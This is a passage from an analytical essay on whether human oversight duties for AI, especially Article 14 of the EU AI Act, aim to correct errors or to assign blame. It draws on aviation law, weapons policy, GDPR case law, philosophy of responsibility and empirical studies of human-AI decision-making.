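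Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits case, the software company could hide the risk score until the officer had opened the payroll records. It could also tell the agency how many flags one person can review properly in a day.

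Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a "stop" button.

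The benefits officer can reject a flag, but she can hardly interpret one correctly from what her screen shows. Even with all five abilities, she could only correct outputs or stop the system. Other provisions of the Act cover repairing faulty systems.

This list suggests that oversight is meant for correcting system behaviour. If legislators had only wanted someone to hold responsible for each decision, they would have had no reason to require that the person understand the system's limitations or be able to stop it. The practical effect could still be different, because the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" lets providers argue that an overseer needed less help than she later says she did.

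Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that identifies people from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, which makes these two people a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Recital 73 gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a wrong match in these areas could do a great deal of harm.

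The two-person rule supports both readings better than anything else in the article. A second reviewer may notice a mistake that the first one missed. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match, so an investigator will know whom to question. That record could help assign blame, or it could help a deployer find out that its reviewers confirm every match within two seconds and need more time.

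### What the deployer must do

Article 14 deals with whether a person can oversee the system, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign that job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Corrêa and colleagues note that deployers are free to organise the work as they see fit, and that the Act never expressly requires them to give overseers enough time. "Necessary support" probably has to include time, but the drafters could have made that explicit.

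The division of labour between the two articles fits badly with the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes that include interface design, how the system presents information, tiredness, workload, training and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the officer's workload and training and runs the office where any bias would develop. Yet only Article 14, which binds providers, mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26(2), since a legislator who thought the bias important enough to name presumably wanted somebody to address its causes.

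Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as mere notification. The software company might add a warning about over-reliance to the manual, and the officer might read it on her first day and then approve 120 flags. They argue that this would not be enough, and that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a provider has to assess whether its measures actually make people aware of the bias.

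A violation would still be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely shows that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at the information given to overseers or check time stamps for signs of inattention. People will also sometimes disagree about whether there was an error to catch. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring software provider treats a group's selection rate as a sign of unfairness if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness, but her employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If she lets the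 result stand, it is hard to tell whether she deferred to the system or used her own judgement.

### When the duties apply, and what is still missing

None of these duties has yet applied to a high-risk system. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The benefits algorithm would fall under the earlier date. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, shows no changes to the oversight rule in Article 14.

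The Act leaves much of the detail to Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and to harmonised standards, technical specifications that help companies show that they comply. Corrêa and colleagues, publishing in June 2025, described the guidelines as still to come, and Laux and Ruschemeier wrote the same year that standards bodies were still drafting the standards. Corrêa and colleagues also mention that the International Organization for Standardization was developing separate guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for organisations of all kinds.

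Writing a standard for oversight is harder than writing one for documentation or cybersecurity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that inspectors can check the other two with quality thresholds and checklists, but that these methods don't easily capture whether oversight is effective. A checklist can't confirm, for example, that a tired officer would press the stop button. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers an account of effective oversight that it presents as more useful in practice than the Act's. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. They admit that the most rigorous option, an experiment on each oversight arrangement, would probably cost more than legislators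 and standards bodies would want to impose.

### Accountability as a reason for oversight

The responsibility reading has some support in the legal literature on the Act. Corrêa and colleagues reviewed writing from several disciplines and found three claims about how oversight makes AI fairer, namely that it can reduce bias and error, bring empathy into decisions, and provide accountability, since nobody can hold an AI system liable. They write that human oversight "facilitates the allocation of liability to certain overseers" when an AI system produces unfair outcomes. Their example is a health professional who confirms an AI diagnosis and can then be held accountable if the patient is harmed.

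Supporters of the responsibility reading could fairly cite that claim, which is close to a plain statement of their view, but Corrêa and colleagues found it in academic literature, not in the drafting record. They write that accountability is not a focus of the Act, because the Act does not directly regulate liability, and they cite Article 14(2) for the view that oversight is primarily there to prevent or reduce risk. They do expect the Act to affect who answers for harm, since it distributes duties among providers, deployers and overseers, but that is an expected effect rather than the Act's stated purpose.

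Corrêa and colleagues also think that the Act handles accountability badly. It gives providers most of the power to decide on oversight measures, although deployers know more about how they will use the system. It says little about how deployers should organise oversight, which risks putting a disproportionate burden on the appointed overseers, whom Corrêa and colleagues call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They want the deployer to answer for defining and testing the overseer's tasks, because no one else can specify them. If the drafters had wanted to assign responsibility sensibly, they would presumably have matched it to control more closely. The Act might look much as it does if they had wanted a scapegoat, but also if they were thinking about product safety and paid little attention to blame.

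### From ineffectiveness to intent

Someone who suspects that blame was the purpose all along could argue as follows:

1. Overseers cannot reliably correct high-risk AI systems.
2. The drafters knew this, since they wrote automation bias into the law.
3. They kept the oversight duty anyway.
4. Therefore, the duty's real function is to provide someone to blame.

Research cited by Corrêa and colleagues supports the first premise. In it, overseers with training, authority and time still detect errors poorly. A later section examines the experiments. But Article 14(2) refers to minimising risks, and an overseer can do that without being reliable. If the benefits officer stopped one wrong flag in ten, she would be a poor safeguard, but some families would keep their income because of her. The argument needs the stronger premise that overseers do so little good that no sensible legislator would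 require them as a way to correct errors.

The second premise is true only in a weak form. The drafters knew that people tend to over-rely on machines, but that doesn't mean they thought this bias couldn't be corrected. Parliament thought training and safe design could overcome it, and the Act's requirement that people be aware of the bias suggests similar optimism. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear whether the legislator thought awareness was enough to correct the bias.

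The drafters also didn't apply what they knew consistently. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list of sensitive uses from the high-risk category. One exemption covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption ignores the risk that people may over-rely on such a system too. Drafters who had privately concluded that human review doesn't work probably wouldn't have made an exemption depend on it, unless they were being cynical. It seems more likely that they overestimated human review.

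The third premise holds. The duty survived three years of negotiation, and the Omnibus left its wording alone.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if legislators who keep a rule despite doubting that it works must want it for the sake of blame. Legislators know that many people break speed limits, but this doesn't show that they set the limits in order to fine people. They may expect a partial benefit, or they may have misjudged how drivers behave.

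The oversight duty may also stem from error or convention. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that lawmakers can base rules on overly simple assumptions about how oversight works in practice, which leaves the resulting duties unclear or lacking in detail. Koulu observes in *Human Control over Automation* that people often assume ethical AI requires human control. Legislators may therefore have included oversight because a law on trustworthy AI would have looked incomplete without it.

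Laux and Ruschemeier suggest another explanation, based on autonomy. The Act warns overseers against trusting the machine too much but not against trusting it too little. This would make sense if the legislator preferred tolerating some human mistakes to letting machines gradually take over decisions. The explanation also fits the guidelines, the White Paper and recital 27. If it is right, the drafters could have wanted human overseers despite knowing that they make mistakes, and for reasons unrelated to blame. But Laux and Ruschemeier offer it as an interpretation of the text, not as something the legislators said.

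There would be stronger evidence for a blame-based purpose if the Act had placed a legal duty on the individual overseer, presumed her to be at fault when harm occurred, or released the provider from its duties once she had approved an output, because such provisions would be hard to explain otherwise. Articles 14 and 26(2) do none of this. They place duties on providers and deployers, who must equip and support the overseer. Minutes in which negotiators discussed who would take the blame would also be evidence, but their absence proves little because few people would put such a motive in writing.

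The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that the drafters could have foreseen that overseers would take blame for failures they couldn't prevent, and did little to stop it. They named automation bias but didn't mention workload or guarantee time for review. The EDPS seems to see the problem the same way, since it recommends ensuring that oversight "is not misused as a fall back responsibility in system failures". The word "misused" implies that oversight has another purpose.

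### Whose intention?

The argument also assumes that "the drafters" had a single intention. The Commission wrote the proposal, hundreds of members of Parliament voted on it, and 27 governments negotiated it through the Council. A Commission official might have seen Article 14 as ordinary product safety law, while a member of Parliament cared about dignity and a national government wanted someone its courts could question. All three could have supported the same sentence about preventing risks for these different reasons.

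The surviving documents don't represent these groups equally. The White Paper and the proposal show how the Commission argued, and Parliament's opinion shows what worried Parliament. Parliament's warning about automation bias is missing from the final recitals, perhaps because the Council disagreed with it, someone wanted a shorter text, or the negotiators thought Article 14 already covered the point. Claims about what "the EU" wanted from overseers therefore deserve much less confidence than claims about the purpose all three institutions agreed to put in writing.

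The purpose written in Article 14(2) has legal consequences, regardless of what anyone privately hoped oversight would do. Laux and Ruschemeier rely on the word "effectively" to argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, and a court could rely on the wording of Article 14(2) in the same way. A provider whose system left the overseer unable to spot its errors could hardly defend the design by saying that the overseer was there to take responsibility for them.

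## Laws and doctrines that state responsibility as the purpose

Article 14 of the AI Act states that oversight aims to prevent risk, and doesn't mention who should be held responsible. Rules in some other fields explicitly require a particular person, or at least some person, to be responsible for what happens.

### The pilot in command

Aviation law assigns responsibility in the plainest terms. Under the American regulation 14 CFR 91.3, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. Unlike Article 14, section 91.3 makes a particular person responsible without describing what the aircraft must let the pilot see or do, which other aviation rules cover.

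The regulation gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this authority to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the other flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and the regulator can then ask her for a written report. This is fair by Duff's principle, because she answers for a job she had the authority to do.

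Automation strains this arrangement because the pilot has authority over the operation of the aircraft but not the design of its autopilot. Elish observes that the wording has stayed the same for decades while software took over most of the flying, and that courts have consistently treated the pilot's final authority as settling who is liable. She also accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer. A rule that concentrates responsibility on one person can therefore coexist with a good safety record, though it may have contributed little to it.

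Some of the credit probably belongs to investigators who ask why a crash happened rather than who was responsible. Elish mentions Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident occurred. He wanted categories such as error induced by the aircraft's design. That category gives an investigator a reason to recommend changing the aircraft, whereas section 91.3 assigns responsibility only to the pilot.

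### Weapons and the UNESCO recommendation

Responsibility is also an explicit aim in the international talks on autonomous weapons held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that a responsible chain of human command and control should help ensure accountability. On this view, commanders have to stay in charge partly so that someone can answer for an unlawful attack.

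But the principles also have a corrective purpose. Under another principle, the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. The attack itself has to comply, so being able to court-martial a commander afterwards is not enough. The principles are not binding, and they don't specify how much control a commander needs for either purpose.

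US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, puts more weight on correction. Its stated purposes include reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Developers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", test the weapons rigorously, and give trained operators an interface they can readily understand. The directive also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. Its demands on developers resemble Article 14 far more than section 91.3, although one might expect it to focus on blame because a wrong decision can kill people.

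States have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2023, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group is to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Whether the instrument requires control, accountability or both will matter, because a state could satisfy a rule that required only accountability by naming an officer for each weapon.

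UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) links oversight to responsibility most openly. Its passage on human oversight asks states to ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle to physical persons or existing legal entities. It adds that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. This form of the responsibility reading is fairly benign, because it covers design as well as use and doesn't call for an individual to take the blame. "Legal entities" include companies and public bodies, so in the benefits case the agency or the software company could be held responsible. The passage's weakness is that it doesn't require whoever is held responsible to have had control.

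### What "abdicating responsibilities" meant

In European data protection law, the purpose of requiring human involvement in decisions has shifted. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces this idea to French legislation of 1978 and quotes two explanations the European Commission gave while drafting the directive.

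In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone. Bygrave connects this fear to human dignity. A family could object to being left out of the benefits agency's decision even if the algorithm never made a mistake, so the 1990 rationale fits neither of the two main readings.

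In its 1992 explanation, the Commission wrote that a computer's result appears so objective that a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Bygrave interprets the passage as a fear that people would do less investigating and deciding. The "responsibilities" are mainly tasks, so this is the prospective responsibility that the correction reading is concerned with. Out of context, the phrase could seem to support the responsibility reading, because it suggests an official who escapes blame by blaming the machine, but the Commission was describing an official who has stopped judging.

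The Commission thought an employer should not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A bank could grant loans automatically on a good score, but after a bad one it might delay its final answer until a person had studied the case. In both examples, someone checks the result that would hurt the applicant. The Commission was describing what later researchers call automation bias, which Article 14 named three decades later.

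The right was weak. According to Bygrave, a person who successfully objected could make the organisation critically review the criteria behind the decision, but the organisation did not have to change them. He also thought "solely" had to cover decisions that a person formally made without actively assessing the computer's result. Otherwise, a person's signature alone would have exempted a decision from the rule.

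### From token gestures to meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 and made the rule stricter. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, treats it as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

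Under the GDPR, therefore, a person who takes part before a decision can place it outside the prohibition, and one who intervenes afterwards can correct it. The first possibility gives organisations an obvious reason to add a person who contributes nothing. To prevent this, guidance from Europe's data protection authorities bars organisations from fabricating human involvement and requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The benefits officer, who never sees the payroll records, would struggle to meet that standard.

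The guidance also recommends that organisations check repeatedly for errors and discrimination and feed the results back into the system's design. This corrects the system without depending on one official to notice a bad result. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) likewise argues that human intervention is not a panacea. It gives a key role to data protection impact assessments, before an organisation introduces a system and throughout the system's life. Its subtitle describes humans as "essential pre-requisites against abdicating responsibilities", which echoes the Commission's phrase of 1992.

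The CJEU's case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the decisions. If the court accepted that argument, a human at the lender could shield SCHUFA from responsibility even though its score had largely determined the outcome.

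The Court rejected this. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower interpretation, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information.

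The judgment describes the purpose of Article 22 as protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing. The safeguards it cites include measures to minimise errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. This language is mostly corrective, but the Court also cared about accountability and put the duty to explain on the company that could explain. This is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone. If the benefits officer approved nearly every flag, a court might similarly decide that the flag was the real decision. That would extend the ruling, though, because SCHUFA sent its scores to separate companies, while the officer works for the agency that runs the algorithm.

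Legislators have recently tried to define how much a human must contribute to a decision. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but regulators and courts must still decide what counts as "meaningful". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive approach based on safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, began consulting on updated guidance the following month.

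California's 2025 privacy regulations went further. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions describe a person who could correct an error, and they don't mention liability or blame. They are more concrete than anything in the UK statute, but they don't guarantee enough time for review or any particular accuracy.

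A business that meets these requirements avoids other obligations to consumers. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the final regulations exclude decisions with human involvement. An article in the National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and says it spares companies burdensome compliance work. The consumer therefore gets a reviewer in place of notices and rights that the regulations would otherwise provide. That may be a reasonable exchange if the reviewer catches a good share of the errors. Otherwise, the consumer has less protection and the company can say that a human made the decision, even though the rule is worded as a way to correct errors.

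### Why require someone who can answer?

None of these texts explains why it would be bad if nobody were held responsible for what a machine did. Philosophers have offered an argument, usually in discussions of what they call the "responsibility gap".

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator usually meets this condition. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so its programmers may be unable to predict its later behaviour and its operators may be unable to influence it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of their actions.

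Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and neither they nor the commander who sent it could control what it chose. The machine itself cannot suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

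This is a serious reason to want an answerable human, rather than a wish for a scapegoat. Besides compensation, victims of a wrongful killing may reasonably want someone to acknowledge the wrong, explain it and face its consequences. But the argument supports a human only if she is really in control. If an officer were assigned to watch Sparrow's aircraft but couldn't tell whether the people below had surrendered, she would be the wrong person to hold responsible. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use the weapon, and adding a nominal overseer doesn't answer his objection.

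Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the gap appears only if responsibility is a single thing with strict conditions. People hold one another responsible in several ways. They can demand an explanation from a developer, or insist that she do better, without proving that she controlled the particular outcome. This seems right about accountability but less convincing about blame, since a developer may have an excellent explanation for a death and still not deserve punishment for it.

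Others accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but doubt that it matters much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products, which fail at some rate even when everyone involved has done their job. If a weapon fails more often than the accepted risk allows, whoever built or approved it can be at fault. If the risk stays within a level that was fair to the people exposed to it, there may be nobody to blame for a death. A robot could then be preferable if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, even if nobody was responsible for some of those deaths.

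Their reply depends on someone having set the acceptable level of risk fairly and checked that the weapon met it. It mostly shifts responsibility from the operator at the moment of attack to the officials and engineers who decided that the weapon was good enough. In the benefits case, the responsible person would be the manager who accepted a certain rate of wrongful flags, if any manager calculated one.

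### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to define the kind of control needed for responsibility to be deserved. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this theory to systems made up of people and machines, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

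The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. For the benefits algorithm, one such reason is that a family entitled to support should keep it. If the algorithm tracked this reason, its output would change when a payment turned out to be back wages, but it flags the family either way.

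The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects because of her role. She might be an engineer or a manager, and need not be the person operating the system.

Tracking corresponds to the correction reading, since both concern whether the system ends up doing what it should. Tracing corresponds to the responsibility reading, because it requires someone who can answer for the outcome. But tracing requires more than many sign-off rules do. The agency can easily connect the benefits officer to the decision through her login, but she doesn't satisfy the tracing condition because she is in no position to understand how the algorithm treats back pay. A moral crumple zone forms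 when people assign responsibility to someone who doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, or who satisfies it much less well than someone else does.

A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose a senior manager knows exactly how the algorithm misreads back pay and understands that families will hold her to account for it, but keeps it running because repairs are expensive. The system meets the tracing condition, and she deserves much of the blame, but it fails the tracking condition and families keep losing their income. Now suppose a later version handles back pay correctly and responds to every other reason that a fair official would consider, but its developers have left and nobody at the company or the agency understands what it can do. That version meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, because nobody could foresee or explain any mistakes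 it made.

The two conditions often support each other in practice. Someone who understands a system and expects to answer for it has a motive to make it track the right reasons and is more likely to know how. This is the best argument for treating responsibility as a means of correction, but it is much stronger for the manager than for the officer, who could fear blame and still be unable to see the payroll records.

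Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count, and tracing doesn't settle this. The agency wants to stop fraud cheaply, the legislature wants eligible people to receive benefits, and the family wants a hearing before it loses its income. An algorithm could respond perfectly to the agency's reasons without responding to the legislature's or the family's. Even if only *relevant moral* reasons count, people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and in a public programme that is partly a question for the legislature.

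Neither condition requires a human to watch each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control, and that designers and policymakers can exercise control from further away. Section 91.3, however, makes the pilot in command responsible during the flight, and California's exception applies only if someone reviews the individual decision. Such laws assume that someone close to the decision can understand it well enough to answer for it, and they usually also assume that this person can improve it.

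## When a human overseer can correct a system

Whether a person close to a decision can improve it depends on what she can do, what she can find out, and the state she is in when the decision reaches her. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and her co-authors, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, use these factors to define effective oversight. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if she is in a position to do that.

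### What an effective overseer needs

On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give her this, and neither does an override that everyone else ignores. A button that would halt a whole production line does, even if she rarely has a good reason to press it.
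- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who badly needs sleep may lack self-control in this sense. So may someone whose job of watching driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
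- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour could meet the other three conditions, but he would be adding to the risks.

All of these are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone checking an admissions algorithm may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

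Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of her situation, and self-control. They summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This brings the two readings of oversight requirements closer together, because an overseer who can't correct an error for lack of power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible for it either. People who blame her anyway are treating her as a moral crumple zone. A legislature that wanted someone who could fairly answer for a system would therefore have to give her nearly everything she needs to correct it.

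The slogan does not predict who will be blamed. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a blueprint for law, and an employer can discipline an overseer who meets none of the conditions. The definition also needs careful application when an overseer doesn't know a relevant fact. Suppose an official could open a claimant's payroll records but never bothers to. She doesn't know about the back pay when she approves the flag, yet most people would still blame her. Under the definition, she can still be responsible for the earlier decision not to look, since she knew the records existed and could have opened them.

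The benefits officer has no such records. She has causal power over each flag but none over how the algorithm treats back pay. Her epistemic access is poor, and her self-control probably declines over a day of 120 flags. Nothing suggests that her intentions are bad, although they could come under pressure if her manager judged her by the number of payments she stopped. She is therefore not an effective overseer, and by the same test she isn't morally responsible for missing the back pay. Her managers may well be responsible, because they decided what her screen shows and how many flags she gets. The definition allows several people to be responsible for the same risk.

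Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, divides the requirements of Article 14 a little differently in a 2026 commentary on the AI Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, her chapter uses the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment as markers. Authority and comprehension roughly match causal power and epistemic access. Environment is a useful addition because an inspector can observe a workload or shift pattern more easily than an overseer's self-control.

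Fink describes civil servants as set up to fail when they must answer for AI-assisted decisions without the understanding or time to influence them. She thinks humans are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give the affected person a hearing. In the benefits case, a hearing might also improve accuracy. In a five-minute phone call, the family could tell the officer about the back wages, which the officer could not learn from the risk score.

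How much power an overseer has also depends on when the system consults her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle, a concept from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can ask for answers, to distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the program's result stand or halt it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to take or leave. In an endpoint action, the program does its work and then hands over to the person once, and her answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, the program consults her repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance, as when a route planner asks why the driver is travelling and when she has to arrive, and then suggests the train.

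The benefits officer's role is close to trivial monitoring, since she can only let a flag through or stop it. In an involved interaction, the algorithm might prompt her, before calculating a score, to say whether the second payment came from a new employer. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this kind of set-up has the greatest potential for safety. But the more often a person's answers redirect the computation, the harder it becomes to predict or explain what the whole system does. Their argument is also theoretical, and an officer with four minutes per flag might answer such prompts as carelessly as she clicks "approve".

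### Green's survey and the Detroit arrest

Few laws require a check that overseers meet conditions like these. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, often to reassure critics of a controversial algorithm that staff could override it. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely.

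Green argues that these policies have two flaws. One is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. He reviews studies in which people deferred to wrong outputs, and others in which they overrode correct ones. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually to detain them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

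Green argues that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is persuasive when the overseer has no more information than the algorithm, but weaker when she has information the algorithm lacks, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

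The other flaw is that oversight policies make bad algorithms acceptable and shift responsibility for them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. Green objects that the court relied on judges to make up for the software's errors without showing that they could catch them. He argues that if the software wasn't good enough to use on its own, there was little evidence that human oversight made it so.

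His main example of shifted responsibility is the first known American arrest caused by a faulty facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The city's police chief later said on national television that facial recognition had not failed and called the investigation "sloppy". He added that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

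Green accepts that the police could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible. The department had adopted a system known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The detective probably deserves some of the blame under Sterz and colleagues' test. Nobody forced him to act on the match, and he could have seen the mistake, so he was not in the benefits officer's position. But the case supports much of what the responsibility reading predicts, since the employer punished the two officers closest to the decision and defended the technology. Disciplining them did nothing to reduce the number of wrong matches that reached their colleagues.

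Green's evidence for the second flaw consists of cases like these, so it shows that such blame-shifting happens but not how often. His evidence for the first flaw is broader, but it comes from a narrative review without a pooled estimate and predates the spread of generative AI. Some of it is also open to interpretation, since a judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may be predicting badly or may care more than its designers did about the risk of a serious crime. The studies of facial recognition don't have this problem, because a match is either correct or incorrect.

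### What newer experiments add

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The corresponding figures in the earlier meta-analysis were 0.64 and 0.23. AI agents searched for the new studies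 and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the pattern because the earlier meta-analysis found similar results in an almost entirely different set of papers.

The 0.35 compares the combination of human and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, which in some experiments was the human, so it doesn't measure whether adding a human overseer makes AI worse. Someone deciding whether to require an overseer needs to know how the combination compares with the AI alone. Many of the experiments also had people and AI do a job together, such as creating something, rather than having a person check a finished output. And an average can hide what matters most to a safety regulator, because an overseer who made many small mistakes but stopped one disastrous output could lower average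 performance and still be worth having.

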